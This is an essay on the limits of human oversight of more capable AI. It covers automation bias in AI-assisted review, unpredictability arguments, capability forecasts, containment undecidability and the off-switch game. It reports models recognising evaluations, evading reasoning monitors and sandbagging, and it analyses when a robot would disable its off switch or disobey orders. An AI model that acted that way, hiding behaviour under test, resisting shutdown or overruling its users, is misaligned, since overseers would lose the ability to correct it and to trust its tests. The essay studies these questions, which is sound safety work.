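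These were simple games between models from early 2025, and the escaping side misbehaved only because a prompt told it to, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real oversight. More capable models were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked, but they were no better at getting a working fault past the overseer, which is mildly reassuring. Still, a chain of overseers fails if any one of them fails. If each of ten overseers has an independent 90% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time.

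### The same score with fewer corrections

People are useful overseers only if they catch the AI's mistakes. Complementarity means a human and an AI together judge more accurately than either does alone. It requires that they make different mistakes and that there is some way to tell whose answer to use.

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three people answered each question without help. Their most common answer was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet's answer was right on 65.3%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had given it would have been right on 78.0%.

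Other people answered the same questions with help. In one condition, they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The table converts the percentages into counts per 1,000 questions.

| | Right when the AI was right (653 questions) | Right when the AI was wrong (347 questions) | Total right |
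|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with AI suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |
| Someone who always copies the AI | 653 | 0 | 653 |

With suggestions, people got 48 more questions right where the AI was already right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, so their total barely changed. But if the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes, only the questions the AI got wrong matter (the middle column), and the number people got right there fell by almost half. A person who copied every AI answer would get the highest total without catching any mistakes. Even someone who always chose correctly between the person's answer and the AI's would now score 72.4% instead of 78.0%.

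In the other condition, Gemini divided the questions into subtasks and filled in many of the answers. Total accuracy rose to 64.5%, while accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that looked only at the total would conclude that this help had improved oversight.

Psychologists studying airline cockpits in the 1990s called this kind of mistake automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over one's own correct judgement. It may explain why offering several answers didn't help much. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people rarely picked the right one. On the questions about lying, they did so only 11% of the time, even though nobody had told them which answer was Sonnet's top one.

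The comparison is observational, though. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and had no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill or care. Only 11 people answered the unassisted questions about household robots. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26 points with suggestions, but the assistant couldn't search the web, unlike the version of Sonnet used for comparison. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since corrections fell with two models and two kinds of help.

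### Knowing whose answer to use

People still had something to contribute, which is a reason for optimism. Their mistakes overlapped less with either model's than the two models' mistakes overlapped with each other. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. But people corrected only 127 of Sonnet's mistakes per 1,000 questions, and would have corrected about 217 if their mistakes had been independent of Sonnet's.

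Nobody has found a reliable way to pick out those corrections. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the human and AI answers, based on signals such as confidence. On average, the set-ups scored 0.3 points below the better of the two, even when the researchers chose the best rule after seeing the results. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over AI alone, partly because their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

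*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This is a strict comparison, since nobody may know in advance which of the two is better. Still, the results suggest that adding a person will help less as AI improves.

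The design of AI assistance can probably be improved. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. Both changes are easy to make, but neither will help someone who can't judge the evidence.

### Who checks the assistant?

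An AI assistant that can judge superhuman work is itself hard for people to judge. If they need a second assistant to check the first, they face the same problem with the second. This objection applies to every method in which a person relies on an AI's opinion.

The best reply is that people don't always have to trust the assistant. A critic may be unreliable or dishonest, but if it points to line 212 of a program and gives an input that makes the program crash, anyone can run the program on that input to check. Debate applies the same idea to longer arguments. This reply works only when the assistant finds something a person can confirm. If a critic reports no flaws, it may have missed some or chosen not to report them.

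Reviewers could test for this by planting mistakes and counting how many the critic reports. That would show how often the critic reports mistakes, but only the kinds that people know how to plant.

Using several AI assistants can add little reliability when they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested juries of three AI models on judging whether answers were correct. The best jury scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. When all the models make the same mistake, their agreement could also make a reviewer more confident in the wrong answer.

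Proof checkers face the same objection, but they follow fixed rules that people can program independently. An AI critic has no such rules for deciding whether advice is good or a plan is safe. If it rates a plan as safe and nobody can confirm this, the reviewer is trusting the critic instead of the planner. This may still be an improvement if the critic has a better record or less to gain from the plan's approval, but the reviewer needs evidence for that too.

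## Can people predict what a more capable intelligence will do?

People who can't confirm that an AI's plan is safe might still be able to predict what the AI will do. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge faced a version of this prediction problem when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. In a passage that *Vinge law* quotes, he recalls that the editor John Campbell rejected a similar story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge advised other writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise, or senile.

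Eliezer Yudkowsky later rephrased the idea as a law: "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." An author would have to be as smart as such a character to know what it would think.

Authors can partly work around this limit when they write characters smarter than themselves. Larry Niven, another science fiction writer, observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. An author can also choose only puzzles that the character can solve, and decide that a risky plan works. These tricks are good for portraying speed, but they don't supply ideas that the author could never have had. People overseeing an AI can't use them, because they don't choose which problems it faces or whether its plans succeed.

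### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov can't predict Kasparov's next move. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what such a spectator could mean by calling Kasparov a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. The spectator would guess the same move for either player, whichever looks good to him, but he expects Kasparov to win the game.

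As a program gets better at a task, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after Vinge.

Chess ratings put a number on this kind of forecast. In the Elo system, if one player is rated *D* points above another, the stronger player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Over 100 games, 91 points could come from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws.

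| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A spectator can use this formula without knowing how the pieces move. But it makes forecasts from ratings based on past games, and an AI has no rating for something it is attempting for the first time.

Forecasting the result of a chess game takes more than guessing each move. In a thought experiment on Arbital, a spectator assigns a probability, on every turn, to each move open to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The spectator's predictions for the next move are identical for both players, but he should expect Deep Blue to do far better. When a move surprises him, it is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, and probably better than anything he had thought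 of if Deep Blue did.

A reviewer who finds an AI's proposal bizarre should ask how good the AI's record is on that kind of task. If it has a long record of beating experts, the strangeness is weak evidence of a mistake. A mistake is the more likely explanation when the AI has no such record, as with the AI agents whose research papers two experts rejected.

Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that anyone can predict the outcome of a process without predicting its steps. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't guess a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. A commenter replied that this isn't mysterious, because a thermostat set to 20°C works the same way. Nobody knows when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the room will stay at about 20°C. The commenter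 seems right, since the outcome is predictable because the system corrects for whatever pushes it off course.

Prediction can fail quickly when nothing corrects the errors, and greater intelligence doesn't help much. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to the size of a disk. A superintelligence would face this limit too, so it would have to deal with some surprises as they came. Even someone who could read its plans couldn't always tell what they would lead to.

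### Does the driver want you to catch the flight?

These forecasts depend on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky can predict that he will reach the airport because he knows his friend wants him to make his flight. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss it, the friend's knowledge of the city would make missing it more certain. Chess is an easy case because the rules define winning and nearly everyone who enters a tournament wants to win, though even in chess, Kasparov might let a child beat him.

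Greater capability can't make up for doubt about an AI's goal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a woman is 80% sure an AI is pursuing the result she wants, and that she won't get it otherwise. If the AI succeeds at 91% of what it attempts, her chance of getting that result is 0.8 × 0.91, or about 73%. If it succeeds at 99%, her chance is about 79%. Her chance can't exceed 80%, however capable the AI is. In the other 20% of cases, a more capable AI is better at achieving something else.

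Deep Blue's programmers knew what it was trying to do because they wrote the goal into it. The developers of a language model train it on examples and ratings, then have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. A user who assumes that it is trying to do what she asked will sometimes mispredict it, however well she understands its abilities.

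People can sometimes guess an agent's methods without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables were there to carry electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for. Energy and money are useful for many purposes, so we can reasonably guess that a capable agent with large ambitions will want more of them. But we can't predict from this how much the agent will want or what it will do to get it.

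### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that it is impossible to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even for someone who knows its final goals. The argument is short:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
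3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.

The supposition leads to a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

What the argument shows depends on how many decisions its first step covers. If it covers all of them, the argument shows only that people will fail to predict some, and they might still predict most. A club player who is no match for a chess program can often tell that it is about to take an undefended queen. Arbital also makes an exception for domains so simple that people already know the best way to play. Anyone who knows noughts and crosses can predict that a superintelligence trying to win won't lose, and that a careful child can hold it to a draw.

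If the first step covers only some decisions, the third step is false. A receptionist who knows that a physicist has coffee at ten every morning can predict that decision without being as smart as the physicist.

The third step also fails when people have computers. If a superintelligence is a program, someone with a copy could run it on the same input to see what it decides. Similarly, anyone with a strong chess program on their phone can find out what it would play and make that move without being a strong player. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that whoever writes a superhuman chess algorithm gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". But running a copy takes about as much computing as running the original, and the copy has to receive exactly the same input, which is hard to arrange for a system that deals with the outside world.

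Yampolskiy accepts that people may still make statistical forecasts that are better than chance, and he quotes others who are more optimistic. Nick Bostrom thought we could predict that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that we could predict much more by working out what values its makers would have. Michael Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that we can't make useful predictions, and proposed using the laws of physics to rule some futures out. Nielsen's approach seems safer, because predicting from the makers' values assumes that they would succeed in giving those values to the machine.

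Yampolskiy's proof doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". A chess program is harmless even though nobody can predict all its moves, because no legal move can hurt anyone. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way. But that limit applies however intelligent the evaluator is, so it has nothing to do with a capability gap.

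People can't predict, unaided, the decisions of a more capable AI system that depend on its extra ability, and those are the decisions they want the system for. If chemists could predict every molecule that an AI would propose, they wouldn't need the AI. So they have to decide whether to use it without knowing what it will propose.

### Forecasting how capable AI will be

To predict what future AI will do, people also need to know what it will be able to do. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts in the relevant subjects and others superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by 2025. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned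 to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

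On the olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored a much better 0.25. One miss doesn't show poor calibration, but both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. One wrong assumption about the pace of AI could have caused all four errors, so they are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

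Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in the two groups did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median was still no more accurate than that rule. The Institute also found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks to humanity, so the forecasting records from this tournament are no reason to side with either the alarmed or the unworried.

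### Eight months on ARC-AGI-3

Predicting by extending a past trend can also fail badly. ARC-AGI is a series of tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes a comment by François Chollet, a co-founder of the organisation behind the tests, that AI took four years to get from 0% to 5% on the first version. A straight line through those figures would have reached 75% in about 2080, but OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024.

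The third version consists of games without instructions, so players have to explore and work out the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that humans could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored under 1% at the launch in March 2026. ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, had expected the next models to score low but was surprised by how low the scores were. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.18%.

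ARC Prize's *Results* records that a model had nearly solved the whole test by September, and that one had scored 100% by November. But these scores came from an adapted set-up. In the standard set-up, a model has to rely on notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

| OpenAI model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
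|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with the earlier 7.8%, although the two scores came from different set-ups. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the set-up matters for GPT-5.6. Comparing scores on the standard set-up is fair, and the rise there, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very fast. But a forecast of what a model will be able to do is incomplete unless it specifies what software and memory the model will have.

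The test's designers had predicted that even when AI could solve the games, it would need many more moves than people because it would have to explore more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels in the adapted set-up. The designers had thought hard about how human and machine learning differ, and their prediction was proved wrong within six months. They don't claim that Astra can learn anything a human can, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and most of life doesn't.

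### Stop training radiologists?

Some forecasts have overestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists.

Hinton's forecast was about skill at reading scans, but he gave advice about the whole profession. Radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so a machine could match them at reading scans long before a hospital could do without them. The tournament's forecasters underestimated how quickly test scores would rise, whereas Hinton overestimated how quickly a job would change. One job is hardly enough to establish a pattern, but it is a good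 reason to treat forecasts about a machine's skill separately from forecasts about jobs.

Experts with similar knowledge can also disagree widely. Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both study computational complexity, and both believe that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. In late 2026, after a run of AI results in their field, they made opposite predictions about when someone would prove it. In a blog post of 25 November, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far away. In December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

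Fortnow sees no good approach to the problem. That is strong evidence if humans have to find the proof, but weaker if AI can invent approaches that nobody has thought of. But AI's success with other problems doesn't show that it can solve this one. Neither man gave a date or a probability, so it would be hard to score their predictions even after a proof appeared. An outsider can't settle the question by deferring to the experts, and probably shouldn't be very confident either way.

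### Does the system know it is being tested?

Once a system exists, developers don't have to rely on forecasts, because they can run it and see what it does. These tests show how the system will behave in use only if it behaves the same way during testing.

Tests can miss rare failures even in an honest system. If a system passes all of 1,000 tests, and real cases are like the tests, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. If people then use it a million times a day, it could still fail nearly 3,000 times a day.

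A system that can recognise tests causes a different problem, even if it isn't very intelligent. In 2015 American regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

AI models show signs of recognising tests too. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

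Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 2% of other cases. If it recognises half the tests, its developers will measure a failure rate of 1%, which is wrong but still a useful warning. If it recognises 99% of them, they will measure 0.02% and underestimate the problem by a factor of 100. A falling failure rate could therefore mean that a new model is safer, or only that it is better at recognising tests.

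Recognising a test isn't misbehaviour, however. A model may recognise one and still act as it otherwise would, just as someone who realises that a fire alarm is only a drill may leave the building as they would in a fire. Developers can compare a model's behaviour when it mentions being tested with its behaviour when it doesn't, though it may notice a test without saying so.

A test can also mislead people by measuring something narrower than its name suggests. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a benchmark, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz thinks the model is "pretty misaligned" in ordinary use. That is one person's impression, but it and the score could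 both be accurate, because a model can be careful with medical records and still pursue something other than what the user wanted.

He also warns of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. If a model did this during tests, people would underestimate what it can do and might take too few precautions.

Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, and they can keep watching a system after its release. But they have few records of the situations that worry them most, such as a system finding a way to copy itself to an unmonitored computer, so they have to invent them. One unrealistic detail may then reveal that the situation is a test. This is a little like Vinge's problem, except that the testers have to write a scenario that will convince a system that notices more than they do.

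## Can a less capable party control a more capable one?

People can often control things they can't predict. A dog owner can't predict which way her dog will run, but the lead limits how far it can go. Similarly, people might be able to keep a more capable system's actions within limits they have set, even if they can't predict or reliably test it. However, some computer scientists claim to have proved that nobody could do this with a superintelligence.

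### The halting problem

Their argument starts from a result about ordinary programs. Some programs finish their work and stop, while others run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, which will happen. A simple version of the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written such a program, called Checker.
2. A prankster uses it to write a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the code of any program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary then does the opposite. It runs forever if Checker's answer is "stops", and it stops if the answer is "runs forever".
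3. The prankster gives Contrary its own code. Whichever answer Checker gives about Contrary, Contrary does the opposite, so Checker is wrong.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every behaviour that some programs have and others don't. It covers only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out checking properties of the code itself, such as the number of lines.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied these results to AI, and a journal published their paper in 2021. They call a superintelligence containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to predict harm, and they prove that no program can always do so:

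1. Suppose a program called Harm can tell, for any program and any input, whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input for it. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program that runs T on that input and, if T ever stops, does something that harms people.
4. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so anyone could use Harm to find out whether T stops.
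5. T could be any program, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is valid, but it has very little to do with superintelligence. If the new program prints "banana" instead of harming people, the same steps prove that no general method can tell whether a program will ever print "banana". Yet a program that only adds two numbers obviously won't. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular one.

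The definition of containment is also very demanding, because the strategy must never block a harmless action. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious strategy that blocks every action nobody has shown to be safe, though this would block some harmless actions too.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people manage without a general method. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, but we use our phones every day, confident that it won't. They doubt that we could be as confident about a superintelligence. They may well be right, but their doubt doesn't follow from the theorem.

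### Proving things about one program

Alfonseca and colleagues also use "busy beavers" to show how hard containment would be. A busy beaver is a very simple program that starts with a blank tape and leaves the most marks of any program of its size that eventually stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. The best five-state program found left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 nobody had yet determined whether about 40 other five-state programs ever stop.

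In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and confirmed the champion with a machine-checked proof. So people answered the question for all the trillions of five-state programs, even though no method works for programs of every size. But the proof came 35 years after the champion's discovery, and a five-state program is tiny compared with an AI model.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers should build AI from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve them. Many neural networks do a fixed amount of calculation for each answer, so they always stop. If the input also has a fixed size, a computer could in principle test the network on every possible input.

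Checking every case is possible in principle but can take far too long. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each answer as it comes out and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless one. This works for a simple rule, such as requiring a probability to lie between 0 and 1. To check for "a safe plan", somebody would first have to specify what counts as safe, and nobody knows how to do that.

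Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no general method can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself, though he grants that people could verify one fixed system at one moment. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

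This conclusion seems too strong. A system could be restricted to changes with a machine-checked proof that they preserve the safety property. It would have to give up some improvements that are safe but hard to prove safe, which Gumbau Mezquita counts as a sacrifice of generality. But mathematicians publish only what they can prove, and they still find new things. The practical difficulty is again that somebody has to state the property.

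A superintelligence couldn't solve the halting problem either, so these theorems don't put the less capable party at a special disadvantage. They are still a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have a perfect, general test for dangerous AI.

### A robot with an off switch

Wiener worried that people wouldn't know when to switch a machine off. The machine might also prevent them from doing it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so even a machine with no fear of death has a reason to stay on if it has a task to finish.

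*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action that might be good or bad for the human. It wants whatever is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

If the human always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, and both outcomes serve the robot's goal. This holds even if the robot is fairly sure that the action is good, as long as it has some doubt. But if she presses the switch at random, being switched off gives the robot no information about what she wants.

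Real people make mistakes. In a made-up example, an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it waits for a human who never errs, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would be bad. Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The value of waiting becomes

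0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting is better than acting only while 6 − 10*e* is greater than 2, so *e* has to be below 0.4.

That limit equals the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is therefore better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the human has to be wrong less often than the robot would be.

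| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 40% |
| 80% | 6.0 | 7.0 | 20% |
| 95% | 9.0 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

As the capability gap grows, the robot becomes surer of its judgement, and people probably make more mistakes about its proposals. Both changes weaken its reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on its own, where offering the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

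But the robot's confidence also has to be well calibrated. If it is 95% sure of actions that turn out to be good only 60% of the time, and its owner errs 10% of the time, it will act without waiting for her. That gives her an average payoff of 2, when waiting would have given her 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also found that making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants lowers its value to the human, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

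### What kind of mistakes?

In the made-up example, both kinds of mistake are equally likely, but people helped by AI often approve too much. If the human blocks a fraction *f* of good actions and approves a fraction *m* of bad ones, waiting is worth 6 − 6*f* − 4*m*. If the human approves everything, *f* = 0 and *m* = 1, so waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch protects no one because the human never uses it.

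In the original model, people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The chance that they allow an action worth *U* is

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and β measures how unreliable the person is. With β = 10, the person chooses wrongly about 27% of the time when 10 units are at stake but less than 1% of the time when 50 are.

For this kind of person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out how much the robot gains by waiting. If its beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², the gain over its next best option is

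Δ = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*

*S* measures how much the person's willingness to allow an action increases with the action's value. *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random. As the robot becomes certain, σ² shrinks towards zero and the benefit disappears. The bell curve and this pattern of mistakes are usually unrealistic, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error.

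When work is beyond the reviewer's ability, the most harmful mistakes may be the easiest to miss. A drug that kills only patients with a rare combination of five factors looks fine to most reviewers, however much is at stake. If human reviewers tend to make mistakes like this, the original model overestimates how well human oversight works.

The model's largest assumption is that the robot shares the human's goal but is unsure what it is. Developers don't know how to guarantee this for a language model, whose goals they have to infer from its behaviour. If a machine has a different goal, it can't learn from the human's decision whether its plan serves that goal, so under this argument it has no reason to keep the switch.

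The game is also played only once, and the robot learns only from the human's choice. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### When should a robot disobey?

Three of the same researchers studied orders instead of off switches in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). Their robot receives a series of orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. It can obey each order, or it can use her orders to work out what she wants and do that.

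A robot that always obeys a person can never do better than her orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that infers her preferences in the best possible way does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and does better unless she always gives the right order. In their simulations, the robot followed most orders at first but became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. It eventually gained most from disobeying the people who made the most mistakes, though their orders were also harder to learn from.

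The case for letting more capable machines overrule us assumes that the machine has the right model of what people care about. For example, a self-driving car whose model includes only time and cost will treat a passenger's request for the scenic route as a mistake. When Milli and colleagues left some of the things a person cared about out of a robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant things to the model made the robot more obedient and still let it outperform the one that always obeyed.

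"Should Robots Be Obedient?" recommends that robots err on the side of obedience until they have better models of the people they serve. That seems sensible because mistaken obedience is easier to correct. An owner can give a new order to a robot that obeyed a bad one, but a robot that wrongly overrules her may also overrule her correction.

### Gorillas and central bankers

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell also compares people's position with that of gorillas. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now depend on what humans decide. Campanella (2024) uses the same comparison and adds that people risk producing their own superiors "not by accident, but by design".

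The gorilla analogy shows that being stronger, or having been here first, doesn't keep a species in control. It is weaker as a forecast, because gorillas didn't design humans, choose what humans would want, or test early versions of them. People do at least some of this with AI, although their choices don't always have the effect they intended.

Human brains have hardly changed in the last 40,000 years, but for most of that time people were probably only a minor threat to gorillas. The serious threats came later, from guns, logging and farming. So intelligence alone didn't give people control over gorillas. They also needed tools, numbers and a lot of time. An AI might get tools and numbers much faster, because it can use the tools people have already built and developers can copy it.

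Humans are far more intelligent than rats and still can't get rid of them. Babies get their parents to feed them at night, but only because their parents care about them. Neither case involves a machine that people built for a purpose, so they mainly show that a large capability gap doesn't determine which side gets its way.

People who employ experts offer a more encouraging comparison. Economists call the employer the principal and the expert the agent. A legislature may know much less about monetary policy than its central bank, but it can set an inflation target, question the governor and eventually appoint a new one. Like the hip patient, legislators can judge a good deal of the bank's work by its results.

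The comparison also has limits. Experts are people, who care about their salaries and reputations and can go to prison. Legislators can check the bank's economists by hiring others who think in much the same way. With a far more capable AI, the only second opinion might come from another AI, which may make the same mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine has one advantage over an employee, since it has no interests of its own until somebody builds it. Control problems arise because designers can't write down the right goal for every situation, much as lawyers can't write a contract that covers everything.

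### When the checks fail together

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds. Nobody had to state this assumption because it had always been true. Rost imagines a superintelligence with authority over a limited area, such as monitoring treaties, under a constitution that lets people overrule or remove it. Rost assumes the superintelligence at least tries to do its job.

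A central bank, for example, may be secretive about its reasoning but still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its governor if they don't like the answers. One check can therefore make up for a weakness in another. But all the checks depend on somebody being able to judge the bank's performance. If nobody can, published reasons don't help, legislators can't assess testimony, and nobody knows when to replace the governor.

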